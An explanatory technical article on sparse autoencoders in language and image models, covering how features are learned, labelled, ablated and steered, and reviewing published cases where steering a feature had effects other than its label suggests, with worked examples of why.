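# Unexplained feature behaviour and entanglement in sparse autoencoders

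## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call the units features and the full set of them the SAE's dictionary. Many features appear to stand for a single concept, meaning a property that people recognise, such as "France" or "starts with S". That makes SAEs attractive for studying or changing what a model computes. But raising or removing some features changes a different concept from the one they appear to represent, and the cause is rarely obvious. To look for the cause, one needs to know what each step of the method does to the numbers.

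### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list, called the activation, can be treated as a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, or a point in $n$-dimensional space. In some parts of the network each entry belongs to one neuron, and researchers hoped that each neuron would simply stand for one concept.

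Most neurons in a neural network do not correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) develops this hypothesis and demonstrates the effect in small networks. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $n$ dimensions, but far more fit if the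 angles can be slightly off. This causes interference, where the presence of one concept makes others look slightly present too. Interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored extra ones at other angles, which a purely linear network never did. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

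Neurons can also mix unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so few neurons active at once that superposition could not arise, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which one neuron either fires or does not, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and gives the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

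### Encoder, decoder and loss

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, the task is to find the stock and, for each activation, the amounts. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$, with $i$ running from 1 to $M$ and $M$ much larger than $n$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector of $n$ learned weights, and the product $e_i \cdot x$ measures how far the activation points along it. The number $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces every negative result by zero, so that a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

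$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

When feature $i$ is active, it adds a vector in its decoder direction, $d_i$, to the rebuilt activation. The decoder also always adds a constant vector, $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$. The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where researchers at Anthropic applied the method to their production model Claude 3 Sonnet, is

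$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, averaged over many activations. The second, an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to each feature's activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, with no gain in sparsity. This design is still in use. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAE features in multiple-choice question answering, describes the same encoder and decoder with a plain L1 penalty.

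The loss trains an SAE to rebuild activations from few parts, but it has no term for concepts or for what the model later does with the activation. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to rebuild activations is to use the same parts the model uses, but this may not be true. The encoder is also approximate. Recovering many sparse amounts exactly from a shorter list of numbers is hard, and an SAE uses only one multiplication and one threshold per feature. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder deliberately, because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

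The main variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. In a ReLU dictionary the L1 penalty does the work, at the cost of shrinking every active value towards zero. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to language models at OpenAI, keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka training is a change to the loss, and it can go with any of these. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$ and require the first $m_1$ features to rebuild the activation without help, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

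$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and the last term is an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues that keeps features from falling permanently silent. The early features have to be general ones, and the aim is to stop narrow features from taking over their cases. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training in Google's open set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. Their dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. They call the learned units "latents", to keep them apart from whatever features the model really has.

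How much a dictionary leaves out depends on the measure. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with 34 million features. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that of removing the activation entirely.

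### Labels

Training produces features without labels, so another language model usually writes a short description of each one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each snippet, and ask it to describe the pattern. A scoring model then uses this label to predict which of a further set of snippets activate the feature. They estimate that a million labels would cost $200.

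The choice of snippets affects the label. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce a specific label that fails for weaker activations, while using examples from the whole range can produce one too broad to mean much. A poor label can also score well. Gao and colleagues recall a unit from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" received a high score.

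More fundamentally, labels of this kind describe the texts that activate a feature but not what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it promoted the concept of war. The two concepts are related (trade war, bidding war), but a label based only on the activating texts would lead an experimenter to expect a different effect.

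Newer methods try to improve the labels. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free prose, which they find vague and inconsistent, with a structured description language. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use agents to propose competing labels and test them on purpose-written prompts, which gives better results than a single attempt. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a decoder direction in words without using text snippets. Their best version agreed with the reference label for 56% of a broad sample of well-labelled features, and for about 80% of a sample from the front of the dictionary. However, the reference labels came from activating texts, so agreement with them doesn't show that the new labels are correct.

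### Reading, ablating and steering

Reading a feature means computing $f_i(x)$ on some text without changing the model's activations. The other two operations change the activation and then run the remaining layers on the result.

Ablation sets an active feature to zero. Steering either forces the feature to a chosen value $c$ or adds a multiple $\alpha$ of its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues carry out such changes by splitting the activation into $\hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$, changing one feature inside $\hat{x}$, and adding the reconstruction error back untouched. Everything else then cancels, and the new activation $x'$ is

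$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i \quad \text{(ablation)}$$

$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) d_i \quad \text{(steering to a value)}$$

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i \quad \text{(steering by addition)}$$

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) omits the error in its walk-through and replaces the activation with the altered reconstruction alone. The model then receives $x' - \varepsilon(x)$, so any change in its behaviour mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of omitting everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

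The size of the intervention also matters. Templeton and colleagues ablated features at one token position, but steered them at every position and on every input. They usually had to push a feature beyond any value it takes on ordinary text before anything interesting happened. At ten times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. Steering at around a hundred times the maximum typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that steering requires such large values because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, and steering changes only that feature. If so, a steered activation is often one that the model would never produce by itself.

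### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two entries and the dictionary three features, labelled "France", "wine" and "football", with decoder directions

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6,\,0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6,\,-0.8).$$

Each concept direction has length 1, and no two are at right angles. The encoder vectors are $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$ and $e_3 = (0, -1.25)$, with all offsets zero. When only one concept is present, this SAE rebuilds the activation exactly.

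Now take a token such as "Bordeaux", where the model has stored two units of France and one of wine, so $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.4,\, 0.8)$. The encoder gives 1.4 for "France", 1 for "wine" and 0 for "football". The value for "France" should be 2, but it is too low because the wine direction points partly against the France direction. The reconstruction is $1.4\,d_1 + d_2 = (0.8,\, 0.8)$ and the error is $(0.6,\, 0)$.

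If the experimenter ablates "wine" and keeps the error, the new activation is $(2,\, 0)$, which is exactly the two units of France. Running the encoder again now gives 2 for "France" instead of 1.4, so removing wine appears to have strengthened France. If the experimenter leaves the error out, the model receives $(1.4,\, 0)$, which is too little France, and the experimenter would attribute to the ablation of "wine" a shortfall that the dictionary caused.

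Steering "wine" to 3 instead, with the error kept, changes the activation to $(0.2,\, 2.4)$. The encoder now returns 0.2 for "France". The stored amount of France is still 2, since the new activation equals $2d_1 + 3d_2$, but any later part of the model that measures along $e_1$ will get a value close to zero.

### Two kinds of entanglement and four places for the fault

The fall in "France" is an off-target effect, meaning a change in something other than the concept the intervention targeted. People often attribute such effects to "entanglement", a word with two senses. In the first, a single feature represents several concepts. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that learns a "red triangle" feature in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle". In the second, several concepts change together when one feature is changed, even if each concept has its own feature.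 The worked example has only the second kind, because every feature in it represents one concept and is correctly labelled.

An off-target effect may come from the model, which may store the two concepts in overlapping directions or treat them as one in its later layers. It may come from the dictionary, if the model represents the concepts separately but the pressure for sparsity has merged them or drawn the boundary between them in the wrong place. It may come from the intervention, if the feature is sound but the experimenter dropped the reconstruction error or pushed the activation far outside its normal range. Or the label may be wrong, so that the feature's normal effect looks off-target. Templeton and colleagues found a similar ambiguity without steering. Their features matched their labels less closely as the activations grew weaker, and they could not tell whether Claude was using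 weak activations to represent uncertainty, whether features not quite at right angles were interfering, whether the dictionary had failed to separate the features cleanly, or whether the labels were slightly off.

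## Reported cases of features with unexpected effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early systematic report of off-target effects. The company's researchers wanted to know whether steering could make Claude 3 Sonnet less biased. They picked 29 features, most with labels about social bias or politics, from the 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues had trained, and steered them one at a time by addition.

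The researchers first looked for steering strengths at which the model still worked properly. They tried steering factors from -20 to 20 and measured accuracy on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of biomedical questions. For nearly all the features, accuracy held up reasonably well between -5 and 5 and dropped beyond that range. The effects they then measured inside the range are therefore unlikely to be caused by a general loss of the model's abilities.

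### Effects on a second topic

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. One feature, labelled "Gender bias awareness", is active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from -5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on text about age bias.

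Even the effect on gender is odd, since the label might suggest less bias. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model focus too much on gender, which then raised its measured bias. The label may also be misleading, since a label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't necessarily show which way the feature pushes an answer. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example that fits the first explanation. They asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about nursing being historically a female profession. At a factor of 12, well outside the usable range, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

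Neither suggestion explains the effect on age. The same feature also raised the overall BBQ score, so the rise in age bias may be part of a general change in how the model answers questions about stereotypes, rather than the result of a specific link between gender and age.

The researchers found a similar effect on political opinions. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often it chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer. Steering a feature labelled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from -5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, though the feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration. The feature that does concern immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points. This is a little less surprising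 given its full label, which describes foreigners taking jobs from native workers, a narrower idea than opposition to immigration. A political neutrality feature had a larger effect than either, 24 points.

Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. Some evidence for this comes from a test without an SAE, in which Durmus and colleagues put political opinions into the prompt instead of steering. The model chose the anti-immigration answer 16.3% of the time when the prompt expressed general support for abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when it expressed general opposition to abortion. So at least part of the link between the two topics seems to lie in the model rather than the SAE.

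The pattern is not consistent, though. A prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights produced 40.9% anti-immigration answers, far more than the milder version did. Prompts that were balanced, cautious or strongly hostile towards immigration all produced about 51% anti-abortion answers. Anthropic's researchers treat 50% as neutral on these questions, so the model may have been splitting its answers evenly in these cases rather than adopting a conservative position. Part of the 21.6-point rise under steering could also be a move towards an even split.

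The study covers 29 features out of millions. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, which left visible noise, and the 3.9-point effect may be hard to distinguish from zero. They steered the model on the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how it understood the question. They report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much any change of that size moves the scores. They acknowledge that adding a direction may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

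### Labels that do not fit the feature

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, because Claude's features are not public. They used a public set of 32 dictionaries, one for each layer, with about 33,000 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

Much of this worked as Anthropic had described. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos without steering, and about coffee when the feature was steered upwards.

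Other features did not fit their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin, but it used words such as "casket" when they steered the feature strongly downwards. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" was also active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected those words. In both cases, the words that steering changed match the text that activates the feature, so the effects look off-target only because the labels are wrong.

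In a third, less clear case, a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is also active on "exposure" in photography. Steering it downwards removed the word from a passage about camera settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed. A wrong label seems the simplest explanation, since steering again affected a word that activates the feature.

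A feature's label can leave out the context that affects when it activates. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself, but did activate after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

The labels also distinguished poorly between similar features. Layer 18 has five features related to coffee, whose labels mention, for example, coffee culture or wine and coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that closely fitted its label and measured how active all five features were on them. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five sets. They also found three features in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", which were active on different parts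 of a text and had different effects when steered. The label therefore gives an experimenter little basis for predicting what one of these features will do.

### One concept in place of another

In three of the Llama cases, steering produced a closely related concept instead of the labelled one. The numbers in the last column are steering coefficients.

| Label | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
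|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| references to the effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee at 5; hot tea, and only then coffee, at 6 and 8 |
| references to pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Steering with the tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 led the model to mention basketball as well as soccer, but not tennis. Ronge and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that the label may be inadequate or that steering can work in unexpected, indirect ways. They regard the switch from coffee to tea as a first sign that the model was breaking down, because at a coefficient of 8 the grammar also began to deteriorate. The pigeon feature has a strange label. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", so steering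 with it seemed likely to make the model talk more about pigeons, but the feature may represent something broader about birds.

The soccer answer may simply be an artefact of sampling. The researchers show one answer for each setting, and the model chose its words with some randomness, although they fixed the random seed. A slight change in the probabilities can then switch the model from one likely answer to another. Soccer is a common answer to a question about favourite sports, so a weak push in almost any direction might have replaced baseball with it, even if the feature is unrelated to soccer. The robin answer is harder to explain this way because it appeared at three strengths, but all three answers came from the same prompt. Comparing the logits for "baseball", "soccer" and "tennis" at each strength, and repeating the test with random directions, would show whether the tennis feature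 promotes soccer.

The paper is also ambiguous about the size of these interventions. In the main text, the coefficient scales the feature's own output, but in the appendix it multiplies the feature's vector. Steering an inactive feature would change nothing under the first definition but would have an effect under the second. This matters for a prompt like "My favorite sport is", where the tennis feature may have been inactive.

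Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, steering in late layers did little, and steering in the middle layers worked best. Some features had a clear effect at a coefficient of 2, while others needed 10 or more. These results are all selected examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their work therefore shows that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

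### Features that track a number without controlling behaviour

Steering some features has surprisingly little effect. In an informal experiment posted to a forum in 2026, one person fine-tuned Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to adopt personalities given in the prompt as scores for neuroticism and four other traits. Several SAE features correlated strongly with a trait's score, at up to about 0.9, and looked like internal controls for personality. But steering them had little or no reliable effect on the personality of the answers.

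The experimenter then made a steering direction without the SAE, by taking the difference between activations on high-trait and low-trait prompts, for example anxious and calm ones. Adding this direction did change the personality of the answers. Of the 32 dictionary features that best matched the neuroticism direction, 11 distinguished anxious from calm text and none tracked the number. The proposed explanation is that the number-tracking features represent only the symbol in the prompt, which the model has to convert into a representation of the trait before it affects behaviour.

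This is plausible, but the experiment has a serious weakness. In a later check on 90 answers, the neuroticism score in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the answer (-0.015). If the number had little effect on the fine-tuned model's answers, features that encode it could hardly have controlled the model's behaviour. The comparison with the other features is also not fully independent. Both those features and the steering direction came from contrasts between high-trait and low-trait prompts, so some overlap was to be expected.

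The result did not fully generalise. A test of formality on a smaller model, Gemma 2, gave a similar split between the two groups of features, but the steering results were weak and one condition failed. The split disappeared for refusal, where features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with the direction that made the model refuse them.

### Features in image models

Image models make unwanted changes easier to see, because the whole output is visible at once. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, trained an SAE on 1.4 million image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. The SAE had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were ever active. To find out what a feature does, Daujotas changed it in an embedding, added the reconstruction error back, and passed the result to Kandinsky 2.2.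 This diffusion model generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and it can use a CLIP embedding as a guide.

Daujotas applied each feature to the same template picture at 7.5 times its highest normal activation and called the result the feature's icon. A human reviewer judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 icons clearly showed the intended change. Some features barely changed the template. These tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts, so they may have little influence on the images Kandinsky generates, even though CLIP encodes them.

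The 88% figure is encouraging, but it measures only whether the intended change was visible. A picture could pass this test even if other things in it also changed. The labels were less reliable than the icons. Google's Gemini wrote them after seeing the images that most activated each feature and the feature's icon, and the reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 as good or great. One reader who tried the tool found that a feature labelled "Harmful stereotypes" seemed to represent casual photos of trans women in nice dresses. The same reader complained that steering soon pushed the model outside its normal range and made it work badly.

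Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, developed measures of how precisely features steer the part of CLIP that processes images. By suppressing selected features, they improved CLIP's performance on three tests of disentanglement, including one that uses misleading text in images. The best results came from the middle layers, where steering also worked best in Llama.

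Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained dictionaries on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image diffusion model. In one case study, they generated a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party and changed the most active features one at a time. In the block that mainly sets the composition, turning down some features removed the things on which they were active, such as strings of lights or people in the background. Turning down others altered those things instead, changing the type of suit in one case and the shirt in another. In a block that adds local details, three of the nine features they examined lacked the expected effect, including one that is active on pavilions.

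The researchers describe this as turning features off, but the intervention went further than ablation. In the notation of the previous section, they changed the activation to

$$x' = x + \beta f_i(x)\,d_i$$

with $\beta = -6$. Ablation would need $\beta = -1$. At -6, the feature contributes minus five times its original amount, so the model receives a strong push in the opposite direction. The new suit may be a result of that push rather than of the original feature's absence. Features in another block, which affects style, often had opposite effects when turned up and down. One produced blue in one direction and orange in the other.

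There appears to be no well-documented case in an image model where steering one clearly labelled feature turned an object into an unrelated one for no known reason. The nearest example in Surkov and colleagues is a picture that mixes a bunny with a pig, which they made deliberately by subtracting features found in a picture of a bunny and adding features from a picture of a pig. When they tried to delete objects, a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture, perhaps because the prompt still included it. The closest reported cases of unexplained substitution are therefore in text, where tennis became soccer and pigeons became a robin.

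Unwanted changes outside the target object are well documented. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 cases on diffusion transformers, covering 100 target concepts such as "red dress" and "wooden table". For each case, they chose one feature by comparing a text description with the image patches that most activate each feature. They then added the feature's decoder direction only at positions inside the target object's outline, but the rest of the picture also changed. In one generator, SANA-Sprint, the average change outside the outline was between 0.147 and 0.176, depending on the dictionary and on how they selected the feature. These are LPIPS scores, which measure how different two images look and are zero for identical images. In one "red dress" example, doubling the steering strength nearly doubled the change elsewhere without bringing the dress any closer to the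 description.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens because they chose features by what activates them, while the effect on the surroundings depends on what the decoder direction adds to the model. They also steered with the difference between the model's activations for the original picture and for the desired one, which requires no SAE. This changed the surroundings by 0.147, about the same as the best single features, which suggests that the dictionary is not the main cause. Much of the unwanted change would probably occur even with a better dictionary, either because the model spreads information across the picture or because the intervention is too strong. The researchers chose the strength that most improved the target in each case, with no penalty for changes elsewhere, so weaker steering might have changed the surroundings less. LPIPS measures only the size of a change, so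 these averages don't show whether the background changed colour or one object replaced another.

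## The difference between what a feature detects and what it changes

In most of these cases, the experimenter chose a feature by its label and expected steering to produce more of what the label described. This expectation assumes that if a feature is active on X, raising it will make the model produce X. That is often true, as it was for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it depends on several further assumptions, any one of which can fail on its own.

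### From activation to output

The label has to be right to begin with, which it was not for the feature that is active on "coff".

The training loss does not require a feature's decoder direction to represent the same thing that its encoder picks out. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a way to examine both using only the weights. Comparing the encoder vector $e_i$ with the model's input vector for each token gives the tokens that tend to activate the feature. Comparing the decoder direction $d_i$ with the output vectors, from which the model computes its logits, gives the tokens that the feature directly promotes, which may differ from those that activate it.

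What a feature detects and what it changes often should not match. A language model predicts the next token, which usually differs from the current one. A feature that is active on "United" would help prediction most by raising the logit of "States". Other features may not promote any recognisable token. Through attention, a feature can change which earlier positions the model draws information from, or how much later positions draw on the current one. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out, neither list of tokens would reveal such an effect.

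Even if a feature does promote X, the inference holds only if the effect is the same in every context and other concepts stay roughly unchanged, and both assumptions often fail.

### Why one direction can have many effects

Ablating or steering a feature always moves the activation along the line of its decoder direction, $d_i$. If the rest of the model multiplied the activation by a fixed matrix, the logits would also change along a single line, and only the size of the change would vary. The later layers are not linear, however. For a small push of size $\alpha$, the change in the logits is approximately

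$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\, J_c(x)\, d_i$$

where the matrix $J_c(x)$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of the activation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation of this kind to explain why steering effects vary. The direction $d_i$ is fixed, but the sensitivities depend on the activation $x$ and on the rest of the prompt, $c$. Some neurons in later layers are silent in one prompt and active in another, attention links different positions, and normalisation rescales the activation according to its overall size.

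Suppose, for example, that a feature represents France with strength $a$, and two neurons in a later layer use it. One outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + p - 1)$ and promotes "Paris", where $p$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. The other outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + q - 1)$ and promotes "French", where $q$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a language and 0 otherwise. With $a = 1$, ablating the feature makes "Paris" less likely when the prompt asks for a capital, and "French" less likely when it asks for a language. If the prompt asks for neither, both neurons already output 0, so ablating the feature changes nothing.

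Steering gives yet another result. If the experimenter sets $a$ to 3 in the neutral prompt, both neurons output 2, and the model promotes "Paris" and "French" although the prompt didn't ask about either. Ablating the feature in the same prompt would have suggested that it does nothing. The feature is correctly labelled and represents one concept throughout.

### Substitutes that gain by competition

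Another source of unexpected effects lies in the last step of the model, which turns logits into probabilities. The probability of token $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

so the probabilities always add up to 1, and whatever one token loses the others gain. Take a model that is choosing between three countries, and an intervention that lowers the logit of "France" by 3 and affects nothing else.

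| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Japan | 4 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Spain | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.11 |

Japan's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.79 although its logit doesn't change, because Japan was the runner-up and the leading answer's logit fell. The model now answers "Japan" most of the time, so an experimenter who sees only the answers might wrongly conclude that the feature links the two countries.

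This competition changes the tokens' probabilities but not the logit difference between tokens that the intervention left alone. Japan's logit is 2 higher than Spain's both before and after. If removing the feature had specifically promoted Japan, that difference would have grown. France's logit goes from 1 above Japan's to 2 below it, but only because France's logit fell. When one concept seems to replace another, an easy way to check is therefore to compare the substitute's logit with that of another token that the intervention didn't target.

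Competition between tokens may explain why Llama wrote "casket" when Ronge and colleagues steered the "coff" feature strongly downwards, since "casket" is an obvious second choice in a sentence about a funeral. The answer shares in Anthropic's bias study are similarly ambiguous, because steering could increase one answer's share either by raising its logit or by lowering those of the alternatives. But competition only redistributes probability among tokens that were already plausible, so it cannot explain a substitute that was very unlikely before the intervention.

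### How consistent the effects are

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect varies between contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), ablates the same feature in many prompts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. They applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using three dictionaries (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) for the same middle layer, each with about 65,000 features.

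They use two terms from programming to distinguish features by role. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as a country. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. One would expect value-like features to have a steadier effect across prompts, because a pointer-like feature that supports copying has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another.

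The value-like features came from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities. An automatic search selected the features needed to change the model's answer about a city's country while leaving facts such as its language alone. For the pointer-like features, the researchers used four tasks with 50,000 examples each, all of which the model answered correctly:

- copying the word that had followed an earlier sequence of random words
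- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words
- applying rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating single words, which also draws on knowledge from training.

They kept a feature only if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across the task's prompt templates. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and dictionary.

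To confirm that these small sets matter, Hoang and colleagues ablated each set as a whole while keeping the reconstruction error. As controls, they ablated 20 other sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active. Accuracy fell further than the control average in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. Removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas accuracy averaged 93.6% after removing control sets. The smallest effect was on copying with the ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

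The analysis of single features uses a different baseline. It compares the logits for the full reconstruction with the logits for the reconstruction minus one feature:

$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = \ell^{(c)}\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - \ell^{(c)}(\hat{x})$$

Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so the effect of omitting it cannot be mistaken for an effect of the feature. But the later layers then receive an altered activation in both runs, so removing the feature may affect them differently than it would in the unmodified model.

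Each feature's changes, from up to 64 contexts, form what the researchers call an effect cloud. They scale every change to length 1, which gives a set of directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the agreement between all pairs:

$$C_{\mathrm{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

The result is 1 if every change points the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. A feature with a value of at least 0.8 counts as having one consistent direction. For a feature below 0.8, FEGA checks in turn whether the changes point both ways along one line, form a few tight clusters, fill a small subspace of two to eight dimensions, or vary in a few dimensions around a common average. Some of the rest are classed as diffuse, meaning their changes spread over many dimensions. A feature that fits none of these descriptions gets no label.

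The France feature in the small example would fail the first check. With equal numbers of questions about capitals and languages, half the changes would point towards "Paris" and half towards "French". These two directions are at right angles, so $C_{\mathrm{ray}}$ would be a little under 0.5. FEGA would probably class the feature as two clusters.

Only features with at least eight usable contexts were eligible, which excluded between 40% and 59% of the factual features.

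| Features | Eligible | One direction | One line both ways, or clusters | Few dimensions | Diffuse | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context operations, all dictionaries | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Factual, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Factual, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Factual, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

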